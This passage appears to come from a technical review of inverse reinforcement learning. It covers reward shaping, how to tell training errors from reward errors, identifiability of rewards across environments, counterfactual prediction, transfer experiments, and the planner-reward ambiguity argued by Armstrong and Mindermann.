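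The delay comes from shaping. A maze reward that pays only at the exit and one that also pays for each step towards it can have the same best policy, but an agent will usually learn much faster from the second. In the ideal case, with certain outcomes and no discounting, the shaping potential is the value $V^*$ of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward is then

$$r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

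where $A^*$ is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent only has to compare immediate rewards. Standard IRL objectives give no preference to such a reward, because they compare the expert's return with the simulated agent's, and shaping adds the same amount to both.

A policy that fails after a fixed amount of training may therefore have a correct reward that is hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues searched for a shaping potential that would speed up learning. They scored each candidate by how quickly a fresh policy's return rose under the inferred reward, so they didn't need the true reward. With the best potential added, Hopper and Humanoid matched or beat the expert, and Ant scored thousands of points more than it had with the ordinary method. Since shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, an improvement from shaping alone means that the earlier shortfall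 was a training error. Failing to find a useful potential proves very little. The search also took 19,200 partial training runs (64 candidates in each of 300 generations), which is practical only in a fast simulator.

Results can depend on the learning algorithm too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied 5,196 hand-written rewards for a grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. They varied the algorithm, the learning rate and the discount factor, usually training ten agents in each set-up. Some rewards that produced high scores in one set-up produced low scores in another, and the rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

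Only some of that variation is training error. The scores cover the whole of training, so a reward scores lower if the agent learns from it slowly, even if it eventually learns well. The discount factor is also part of the problem the agent is solving, so changing it can change the best policy. The comparisons between algorithms and learning rates are better evidence of training error, and they are enough reason not to trust a reward that has worked with only one algorithm.

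### A wrong reward that trains a good policy

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe an error that repeated training wouldn't have caught. Their agent moves around a small grid, which it sees as a greyscale image, and earns a reward of one for reaching a goal square in the top left or bottom right corner. They fitted a neural network to correct reward labels, which should be easier than inferring the reward from behaviour.

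Michaud and colleagues then measured how much the network's output changed when they changed each pixel. The true rule uses the image before a move to locate the goal, and the image after the move to check whether the agent is covering it. The network's output depended little on the first image. They guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which gives zero if a goal is visible after the move and one if not. In ordinary play the two rules give the same result, because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

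Hand-made images confirmed the guess. When the researchers removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to one. When they added a second goal and put the agent on the first, it gave a reward close to zero.

Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version with goals in both corners, where many of the learned values were wrong. The learned reward for reaching a goal was about zero instead of one, but the reward for being anywhere else was slightly less than zero, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues explain that the learned reward would fail if the grid also had an object that removed every goal when the agent touched it. An agent with the learned reward would head for this object and earn nothing by the true reward.

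### Training for longer

A simulated agent can also behave well because its training stopped before it found a flaw in the reward. This may have happened with the corrected rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The method adds a learned correction to a flawed reward written by a person. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction. The preferences in these experiments came from a known true reward.

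With policies retrained from three new random seeds, the corrected rewards for motorway traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment all produced near-optimal behaviour within the original number of steps. Only the insulin policy got worse with much longer training.

The likely reason is that each round corrects only the faults in the reward that a policy reaches in the training time allowed. Longer training produces behaviour that no round has examined, and the reward for it may be too high. But reinforcement learning can also become unstable over long runs. Training a policy on the true reward for the same length of time would help to separate these explanations. If that policy also got worse, the algorithm would be the most likely cause.

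### Controls with a known reward

Michaud and colleagues' results on the Atari game Seaquest show why such a control is needed. Their learned reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes whenever the player earns points. When they removed the display, the return of a policy trained on this reward fell from 712 to 540. That drop alone doesn't show that the learned reward failed without the display, because the return of a policy trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, even though hiding the score doesn't change when the player earns points. As a share of this control's return, the return from the learned reward rose from 41% to 58%. They report only one policy's return for each condition, so some of these differences may be noise.

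Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger controlled comparison in *CriticHack*. They studied two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, which use camera images to score how well a robot has followed an instruction. The instruction here was to open the middle drawer of three. The starting policy did so in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer by mistake in 14.1%. They trained separate copies of this policy on Robometer, on RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's own record of task completion. They used the same algorithm and amount of training each time, and repeated each condition at least three times.

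| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues can attribute the extra wrong-drawer failures to the reward models because only the reward differed. Without the last row, these failures might look like a side effect of training the robot to open drawers more often. On a real robot, the trained Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, and the task-completion policies did so in 10.0%.

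Anyone tracking only the success rate would have thought that Robometer was working well. The explanation lies in how this kind of training reallocates probability. It penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point $\pi_0$, so the best it can do is

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.6, all other failures score 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Starting from 17% successes and 14% wrong-drawer failures, training raises them to 30% and 25%. Both grow at the expense of low-scoring trials in which the robot opens nothing. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only has to prefer the wrong drawer to failing completely.

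These policies started from a partly trained robot, and the rewards came from general-purpose models rather than being inferred from one agent's behaviour, but the experimental design would work just as well for IRL. The results also suggest that averaging reward models won't remove every error, since two that were developed separately made the same mistake.

### Finding the fault

One check needs only the inferred reward and the original agent's trajectories, not the true reward. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the inferred reward, including the entropy bonus if the decision model has one. If a newly trained policy has a lower $\hat J$ than the original agent, training has failed, because the original agent shows that a better policy exists, though the reward could also be wrong. If the new policy has a higher $\hat J$, the original agent's behaviour isn't optimal for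 the inferred reward, so either the reward or the assumed decision model is wrong, and more training won't fix that.

Leaving out the entropy bonus can make a training error look like an error in the reward. Without the bonus, the simulated delivery driver, who never varies the route, scores higher under the correct reward than the original driver (−1.40 against −1.64), which would seem to count against the reward. With the bonus, the original driver scores −0.92 and the simulated driver still scores −1.40, so the error is in the training, which should have produced a driver who varies the route.

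A fuller diagnosis needs more training runs.

1. Infer the reward several times, and train several fresh policies on each result. If policies trained on one reward disagree, the training is unreliable. If they agree with each other but differ from those trained on another reward, the inference is unreliable. It is important to look at individual runs, since an average can hide a split between complete success and complete failure.
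2. Repeat the training with other algorithms and learning rates, but keep the discount factor fixed.
3. Continue well past the usual stopping point, and track both $\hat J$ and the behaviour itself.
4. Train a control on a known reward, with the same environment, algorithm, starting policy and number of steps.

The true reward of a real driver or mouse is unknown, so the researcher has to invent one for this test. One way is to write a plausible reward, simulate an agent that follows it, and record about as much behaviour as the real data contain. The researcher can then infer a reward from the recorded behaviour, train new policies on the inferred reward, and check whether they behave like the first agent.

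| Result | Most likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| The control also fails | Training, or an environment too hard for the algorithm |
| The fresh policy has a lower $\hat J$ than the original agent | Training |
| The fresh policy has a higher $\hat J$ but behaves differently | Reward or decision model |
| Adding a shaping term fixes the behaviour | Training |
| Longer training raises $\hat J$ but makes the behaviour worse | Reward or decision model |
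| The control succeeds, but every algorithm fails on the inferred reward | Probably the reward, unless it is badly shaped |

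## Testing predictions in environments the agent was not observed in

If several rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment, the observer has to change the environment to separate them, because better training won't. The observer infers a reward from behaviour in the first environment, works out the policy it implies under different dynamics or with different options, records the prediction, and then watches the original agent under the new conditions. In a small example of this, swapping the destinations L and R separated some of the rewards that had tied before the swap.

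Few studies test their predictions in environments where the agent was not observed. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most IRL research has used data from a single fixed environment. Even the earlier studies with several environments aimed to mimic the agent in those environments rather than to generalise to new tasks.

### What a second environment adds

When an observer attaches shaping to actions, the amount added depends on where those actions lead. The family of rewards that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore different in each environment, and a reward that fits both has to belong to both families. Suppose the first environment has dynamics $p$ and discount factor $\beta$, and the second has $q$ and $\beta'$. They fail to separate two rewards if there are potentials $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ that make the same change to the reward of every action in every state:

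$$\beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \;=\; \beta' \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that constant potentials are always a solution, so an observer can at best recover the reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) call two environments sufficiently different if constant potentials are the only solutions. They prove that soft-optimal behaviour in two such environments determines the reward up to a constant.

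One environment always leaves one number per state undetermined, but two environments may be enough. With $S$ states, the equation above has $2S$ unknowns, which are the values of the two potentials in each state. If the system has rank $2S-1$, the only solutions are constant potentials. An observer who knows the dynamics can check the rank before observing the agent.

In the delivery driver example, a second environment supplies the missing information. When jams affect 20% of motorway trips, the driver takes the motorway on 66% of mornings, which gives log odds of 0.663. When jams affect half of all motorway trips, the share falls to 54% and the log odds to 0.157. Only the chance of a jam has changed, so the drop of 0.506 must equal 0.3 times the loss in value from being in a jam instead of at the depot. The jam is therefore worth −1.69. The 73:27 split in the jam then gives −2 for leaving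 and −3 for waiting, and the motorway's own reward is one unit higher than the back road's. The observer hasn't had to assume the reward of any anchor action. Only a constant added to both roads' rewards remains undetermined, and it can't affect the driver's choices because every trip uses exactly one road.

A rise in jams from 20% to 21% would work as well as a rise to 50% only if the observer knew the log odds exactly. The observer has to estimate them from a limited number of trips, and dividing by a small change in the probability of a jam magnifies the error. With 1,000 mornings in each condition, the standard error for the value of a jam is about 0.3 if jams rise to 50%, and about 9 if they rise to 21%.

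Changing the discount factor can also help. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors. This works only if the actions have different consequences, because otherwise a change in patience would reveal nothing about the value of those consequences. An experimenter can set a program's discount factor directly. For a person or a mouse, the nearest equivalent is a constant chance that the task ends after each step, which makes later rewards count for less.

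The two sets of observations can come from different agents. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) analyses two experts who share a reward and act in different environments. It also covers three environments, and a single environment in which only the discount factor differs. With people, a shared reward is a strong assumption. A driver in Copenhagen and a driver in Naples may behave differently because of the roads, their tastes, or both.

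### Choosing the environments

A perfect maximiser reveals less about its preferences than a noisy agent, because its choices show which option is better but not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can overcome this limitation by designing the environments in which the agent acts. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment.

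An observer can never determine the reward's scale or any constant added to it. Experiments with perfect maximisers also cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent indifferent to everything could behave in any way. Amin and Singh treat these ambiguities as differences of representation and aim to remove the rest.

Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by elimination. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state permanently or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. In each of the other states, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The observer raises $\alpha$ if the agent takes the gamble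 and lowers it if the agent refuses. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from zero to one.

The number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the total is about 21: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for rounds of gambles.

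Nobody can rearrange a real environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square x. It may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of those routes. In their example, one new arrangement of walls shows that y is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

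They tested the idea on simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and inference method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. When using a series of mazes, they propose picking each time the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most possible rewards, whatever the agent does in it. They prove that this greedy strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. The same principle can guide which questions to ask people.

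Cao and colleagues need only two environments, compared with 21 for Amin and Singh, mostly because they can use a soft-optimal agent's exact choice probabilities. Their result is therefore sensitive to errors in those probabilities and to departures from the exponential choice rule, whereas Amin and Singh require only that the agent choose the better option.

### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

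Some changes, like the new motorway toll, have effects that every fitting reward predicts alike, so forecasting them doesn't require a second environment. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which ones. Let $r_a$ list the rewards of action $a$ in every state, let $P_a$ be the matrix of its transition probabilities, and choose some reference action $J$. Every reward that fits the behaviour satisfies

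$$r_a = M_a\, r_J + b_a, \qquad M_a = (I-\beta P_a)(I-\beta P_J)^{-1}$$

The observer can calculate $M_a$ and $b_a$ from the data, but $r_J$ could be anything. The data settle a prediction if it is the same for every value of $r_J$.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that, whatever the transition dynamics, an observer can predict how the agent will respond if a known amount is added to any reward or if all rewards are multiplied by the same number. The observer can also predict the response to removing an action if the remaining actions still lead to the same states. If only the dynamics change, the observer can predict the response only if every $M_a$ stays the same, which is restrictive. The observer usually can't predict the response to percentage changes in particular rewards either.

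As an example of a settled prediction, suppose roadworks close the exit, so the delivery driver has to wait in every jam. With the true reward, the motorway is now worth −1 + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.6 and the back road −2, so the driver takes the motorway on 60% of mornings instead of 66%. The log-policy reward also predicts 60%. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the two rewards give the same predictions for any soft-optimal agent when someone removes options, for example by restricting the treatments a doctor can prescribe. The predictions also match if the agent becomes more or less consistent in choosing the best remaining option.

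Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate an unsettled prediction with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9, operating has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10. Economists can't infer all three numbers from the firm's behaviour, so they commonly set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. With the scrap value at zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. With the fixed cost at zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value 120. Both models reproduce the firm's original behaviour exactly.

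The table shows what they predict in a period of medium demand for a subsidy of 0.9 and for a 10% cut in the entry cost. For the real firm these are the same policy, since its entry cost is 9 and 10% of that is 0.9.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering, no subsidy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
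| With 10% off the entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying, no subsidy | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| With 10% off the entry cost | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

The entry cost in the first model is negative, so the percentage subsidy becomes a small tax. In the second model, the firm can pay about 102 to enter and receive 120 for leaving a period later, which is worth 114 after discounting. The model therefore predicts that the firm will keep entering and leaving to collect the difference.

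The same thing happens with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops, using two versions of one model. The first assumed, as an earlier study had, that certain costs of not planting were zero. The second used land prices instead, which led them to reject that assumption. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, which is a settled prediction. Their predictions differed for a tax on fertiliser, in some cases even in the direction of the response.

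Correct assumptions about the form of the reward can determine more predictions. For the simulated firm, Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume that demand affects only operating profits, which the economist can measure, and that the firm can't influence demand. All three models then make the same prediction about a change in how demand fluctuates, even though this changes the dynamics.

Predicting how much a change benefits the agent is harder than predicting what the agent will choose. If every reward doubles, an observer can predict the new choices but not the gain, because any unknown constant in the rewards also doubles.

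When rewards that fit the observed behavior equally well all make the same prediction, that prediction is useful to a government that wants to know the effect of a subsidy. But the rewards all pass or fail its test together, so the observer needs a prediction on which they disagree to choose between them. Testing the shared prediction does check everything the rewards have in common, including the decision model, the discount factor and the assumption that the agent's preferences haven't changed.

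### Acting on the average reward

Sometimes a robot has to act in a new environment before anyone can watch the original agent there. The usual approach is to pick one reward that fits and hope that it is right. Another is to choose the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst reward that fits, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes minimising the average regret over the rewards that fit. If $w(r)$ is the weight given to reward $r$, and the weights add up to one, the average regret of a policy $\pi$ is

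$$\int w(r)\Big(\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big)\,dr \;=\; \text{constant} - J_{\bar r}(\pi), \qquad \bar r = \int w(r)\, r\, dr$$

The first term inside the integral doesn't depend on $\pi$. Expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging the returns gives the return under the average reward $\bar r$, called the centroid. The robot can therefore plan with the centroid as an ordinary reward function.

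The average depends on the weights, and equal weights for all rewards are impossible because the set of fitting rewards is unbounded. The paper therefore limits the rewards, choosing the limits so that every policy the expert might have shown is equally likely in advance. It shows that allowing only rewards between −1 and 1 would favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any data. A drawback of the paper's limits is that they depend on the environment where the expert was observed, so an observer's prior beliefs about a driver's tastes would depend on the local roads.

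Averaging rewards is a sensible way to limit losses, but it doesn't reveal what the agent prefers. Suppose jams come to affect half of all motorway trips. The delivery driver's true reward predicts that the driver will take the motorway on 54% of mornings, and the log-policy reward predicts 66%. If an observer weights the two rewards equally, a soft-optimal agent with the average reward would take the motorway on 60% of mornings, which neither reward predicts.

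### A disabled ant and a school subsidy

The best-known transfer experiment in IRL comes from Fu and colleagues' 2018 paper on adversarial IRL. They inferred a reward from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The modified ant turned to face the right way and crawled, a gait that was not in the demonstrations. It scored about 130 on the true reward, while a policy trained directly on that reward scored about 316. A policy copied from the original ant scored below zero in the new body.

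This is good evidence that a reward can carry over to conditions where a copied policy is useless. It also supports the theory about what makes a reward transferable, because the successful reward depended only on the state, and the new ant failed when Fu and colleagues let the reward depend on actions as well.

But the score measures how well the ant did the task, not how closely it resembled the original agent. The original ant never ran with two disabled legs, so there was no behaviour in the new body to compare with the prediction. The nearest substitute is the policy trained on the true reward, and the ant trained on the transferred reward scored only about 41% as high. Even if the scores had been equal, the two ants might have moved differently.

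A Mexican welfare programme, Progresa, allowed a more direct test. In the late 1990s it began paying mothers in poor rural villages if their children attended school. The government randomly chose which villages would receive the money first, so researchers could measure the effect of the payments by comparing those villages with the others. Todd and Wolpin (2006) modelled parents' decisions about schooling and having more children. They fitted the model without data on families receiving the payments, used it to forecast the payments' effect, and compared the forecast with the result of the experiment.

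None of the families in the fitted data had been paid to send a child to school, but they differed in how much their children could earn by working. A child who goes to school gives up those earnings, so parents' responses to local wages show roughly how they weigh schooling against money. Todd and Wolpin found that the model's forecasts of school attendance tracked the effects measured in the experiment. They also used the model to look for a better payment scheme, and concluded that shifting money from the early grades, which most children completed anyway, to later grades would increase schooling at a similar cost.

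The parents in the experiment were different people from those whose choices went into the model. But random assignment makes them comparable as groups, so the experiment is a fair test of a prediction about a population, though not about any particular family.

The predicted effect of the subsidy is also close to a settled prediction. The subsidy adds a known sum of money to the payoff from attending school and leaves everything else much as it was. Once the model has a value for money, rewards that differ only by shaping give the same forecast. The result therefore supports the assumptions those rewards share, especially that parents respond to a subsidy much as they respond to a child's forgone wages. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has correctly separated, for example, the pleasure of having an educated child from the expected benefits later on.

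### Matching choices with different rewards

In a simulation, the researcher can run the original agent in as many new environments as necessary. *Simulation Studies*, econirl's set of benchmarks for methods from economics and machine learning, reports that almost every method matches the agent's choice probabilities. The methods differ in their estimated rewards, their predictions for changed environments and the amount of computation they need.

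The clearest case is econirl's *Bus engine replacement*, based on Rust's 1987 study. A simulated manager decides when to replace the engines of 500 buses over 80 periods. Five methods came within about one percentage point of the manager's true choice probabilities. Four of them also recovered rewards that worked almost perfectly after payoffs or dynamics changed, with regret of about 0.001 or less. The fifth, a neural method called GLADIUS, had regret of 0.063 under the new dynamics, about 90 times the highest regret among the other four. It had estimated the cost of running an older engine at nearly three times its true value.

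However, GLADIUS did just as badly in the original environment, where its regret was 0.077. This is probably because it learns the manager's choices with a neural network and then fits a simpler reward to the result. The benchmark compares choices using the network, but calculates regret using a policy derived from the simpler reward. Deriving a new policy from the simpler reward would have exposed the error in the original environment.

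In econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), the true reward includes the product of two features, but most of the methods leave that product out. In the original environment, those methods' predicted choice probabilities were off by about 0.10, and their regret was close to one. Behavioural cloning's predictions were off by only 0.018, and its regret was 0.025. The ranking reversed when the benchmark heavily penalised one action. Most of the methods with the wrong reward computed a new policy and had regret of about 0.6, while the cloned policy stayed the same and had regret of 71.

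The figure of 71 reflects only the loss from failing to adapt. An agent with exactly the right reward would have lost about as much if it had kept its old policy. The benchmark can derive new policies only from rewards that are weighted sums of features, so it also kept the old policies for several methods that had learned flexible rewards. It therefore doesn't show whether the flexible rewards, which matched the original choices much better, would also have made better predictions.

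econirl's *Gridworld navigation* leaves out the tests in changed environments altogether. Two of the three features in its reward, a penalty for each step and the distance to the goal, have the same value for every action in a given state. They cancel out of the choice probabilities, so the data can't determine their weights, and a prediction that relied on them would be arbitrary. Anyone planning a transfer test can check for this in advance by looking at the differences in features between actions.

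### When the reward changes too

All these tests assume that the agent has the same reward in both environments. The researcher can ensure this for a program with a written reward function, but for people and animals it is an assumption about psychology, and whether it holds also depends on how the observer has written the reward.

In the delivery example, the reward of −1 for the motorway stands for ten minutes of driving. Suppose heavier traffic makes jams affect half of all motorway trips and also slows the clear stretches, so that they take 12 minutes. The driver dislikes delay as much as before, but the motorway's reward is now −1.2. An observer who kept the motorway's reward at −1 would predict that the driver takes it on 54% of mornings, while one who calculated the reward from driving time would correctly predict 49%. A reward is more likely to carry over to a new environment if it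 describes what the agent cares about instead of the place where the agent found it. The Google Maps bonus for a wrongly marked gate in Nottingham would stop being useful once someone corrected the map.

The agent may also take time to notice the change. A driver who doesn't yet know that jams are more common will still take the motorway on 66% of mornings, as the log-policy reward predicts. An observer who checks too soon could conclude that the driver likes the motorway and doesn't mind jams. It would be better to tell the driver about the new conditions, or wait until the behaviour stops changing.

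Preferences can also change. A mouse that has found more food in a new maze is less hungry, and parents offered a subsidy for school attendance may decide that education is more important than they thought. Adding hunger to the description of the state would account for the mouse's change, if the observer can measure it, but an observer who can add a variable after every failed prediction can explain any result.

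A better check uses more environments than the inference needs. The driver's behaviour with jams on 20% and 50% of motorway trips is enough to recover every relevant reward. It also provides one check, since the driver should leave 73% of jams in both conditions. The recovered rewards then predict that in a third condition, with jams on 80% of trips, the driver will take the motorway on 41% of mornings. If the driver takes it on 55% instead, and sampling error can't explain the difference, no fixed reward can explain all three results under the assumed decision model.

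The interpretation of a failed prediction depends on whether it was settled, meaning that every reward that fitted the old behaviour led to the same prediction. The effect of closing the exit was settled, so if the driver did something else, choosing another of those rewards wouldn't have helped. The error must lie in the estimated policy, the assumed dynamics, the discount factor, the driver's beliefs, the decision model or the assumption that the reward stayed the same. The effect of changing the jam rate was unsettled, so if that prediction failed, the observer may only have picked the wrong reward. The next step would be to look for a reward that fits both environments and test it in a third.

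If no single reward fits, the observer still can't tell whether the driver's preferences have changed or the driver never chose in the way the model assumes. For example, a driver who decides out of habit or plans only one junction ahead could respond weakly to a higher risk of jams while disliking jams as much as ever.

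## When the assumed way of deciding is wrong

A driver who plans only one junction ahead can look like a driver who doesn't mind jams. A simulated agent combines a reward with a decision model, and comparing it with real behaviour tests only the two together. Many rewards fit the behaviour even when the observer knows how the agent decides, and any reward can fit if the observer has to infer that too.

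### A driver who wants to be late

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision model a planner. A planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Every planner has a negative, which treats each reward as its opposite:

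$$(-p)(R) = p(-R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A maximiser of $R$ and a minimiser of $-R$ therefore behave identically. The delivery driver's opposite gets a reward of 1 for taking the motorway, 2 for taking the back road or leaving a jam, and 3 for waiting in one. This driver likes delay but tends to choose the options that bring less of it, and so takes the motorway on 66% of mornings and leaves 73% of jams, as the original does. If jams come to affect half of all motorway trips, both drivers cut their motorway use to 54%. The two minus signs cancel whatever the roads, options or discount factor, so no change of environment can make these drivers behave differently.

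Another possible driver wants nothing and has the policy built in. If that policy were just the two percentages, changing the jam rate would distinguish this driver from the original. But the policy could be a formula that gives the right percentages for any jam rate, and then the two drivers would always behave the same way. The new driver's planner ignores the reward, so we can attach any reward to it, such as one for collecting parking tickets, without changing its behaviour. This implies Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem, that every reward is compatible with every policy.

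This matters to someone who wants to help the driver, but not to someone who only wants to predict the driver's routes. A navigation app that maximised the opposite driver's reward would look for traffic jams. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

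Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K(x)$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A program that outputs a compatible planner and reward needs only a short addition to output the policy, since it can apply one to the other. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output the agent with that policy built in, $p_\pi$, and a reward of zero. If each addition has length at most $c$, then

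$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p,R) + 2c$$

for every compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the right one. The agent with no preferences is therefore always close to the simplest explanation. So is an agent that looks no further than the next action and gets a reward of one for doing whatever the policy prescribes, a close relative of the log-policy reward. Reversing both signs also adds very little.

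They then argue that the right explanation of a human is probably much more complex than these, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and some people change their minds about them after hearing an argument. A planner and reward that match such judgements would contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of the right explanation.

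The inequality is sound, but explanations "close to the simplest" can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a saving of ten bits favours it by about 1,000 to one. Savings of that size depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could design a language that gives the right pair the shortest code. It is harder to see how simplicity could settle the sign of the reward, because a command to find the minimum is as short as a command to find the maximum, and engineers routinely describe the same controller as minimising a loss or maximising a reward.

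Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the agent with no preferences, because that agent takes about as long to choose as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude that agent, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other odd pairs of planner and reward could split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required.

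### What else an observer can use

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If we assume that delivery drivers would rather arrive than sit in traffic, we can reject the explanation that the driver loves delay. Few people would dispute that assumption, even though no record of routes could establish it.

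Evidence from inside the agent can help too. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the winning cards. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that she calculates the odds from the cards, or that she judges Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose. This works only if we know what the variables in the procedure stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

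The remaining option is to limit which decision models are plausible. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption is useful but doesn't exclude the minimiser, which plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some tasks.

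Assuming that a person acts near-optimally settles the sign of their inferred reward, but it may not show which bias they have. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumed that people overvalue immediate rewards might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant with that belief could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

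### Learning the biases along with the reward

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the decision model from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and one underestimated it. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, which makes a nearby reward disproportionately tempting. The naive one didn't foresee its own temptation, while the sophisticated one planned around it. Each of these six also had a noisy version, for a total of 12.

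The learned planner was a neural network modeled on a standard planning algorithm. In one method, Shah and colleagues trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In a second method, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. For comparison, they tried the second method without the initial training, and also trained networks on a fixed assumption that the demonstrator was optimal or noisily optimal. A final method replaced the network with an almost exact planning algorithm.

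The first measure was how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner collected by following the inferred reward. The second was how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions on a new map, with the walls moved and the rewards in the same places.

| Method | Reward obtained, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward obtained, naive discounter | Actions predicted on new maps, naive discounter |
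|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Network, assumes noisily optimal | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Planner and reward learned together, optimal start | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Planner and reward learned together, no optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Near-exact planning algorithm | 71.9% | 96.1% | 24.9% |

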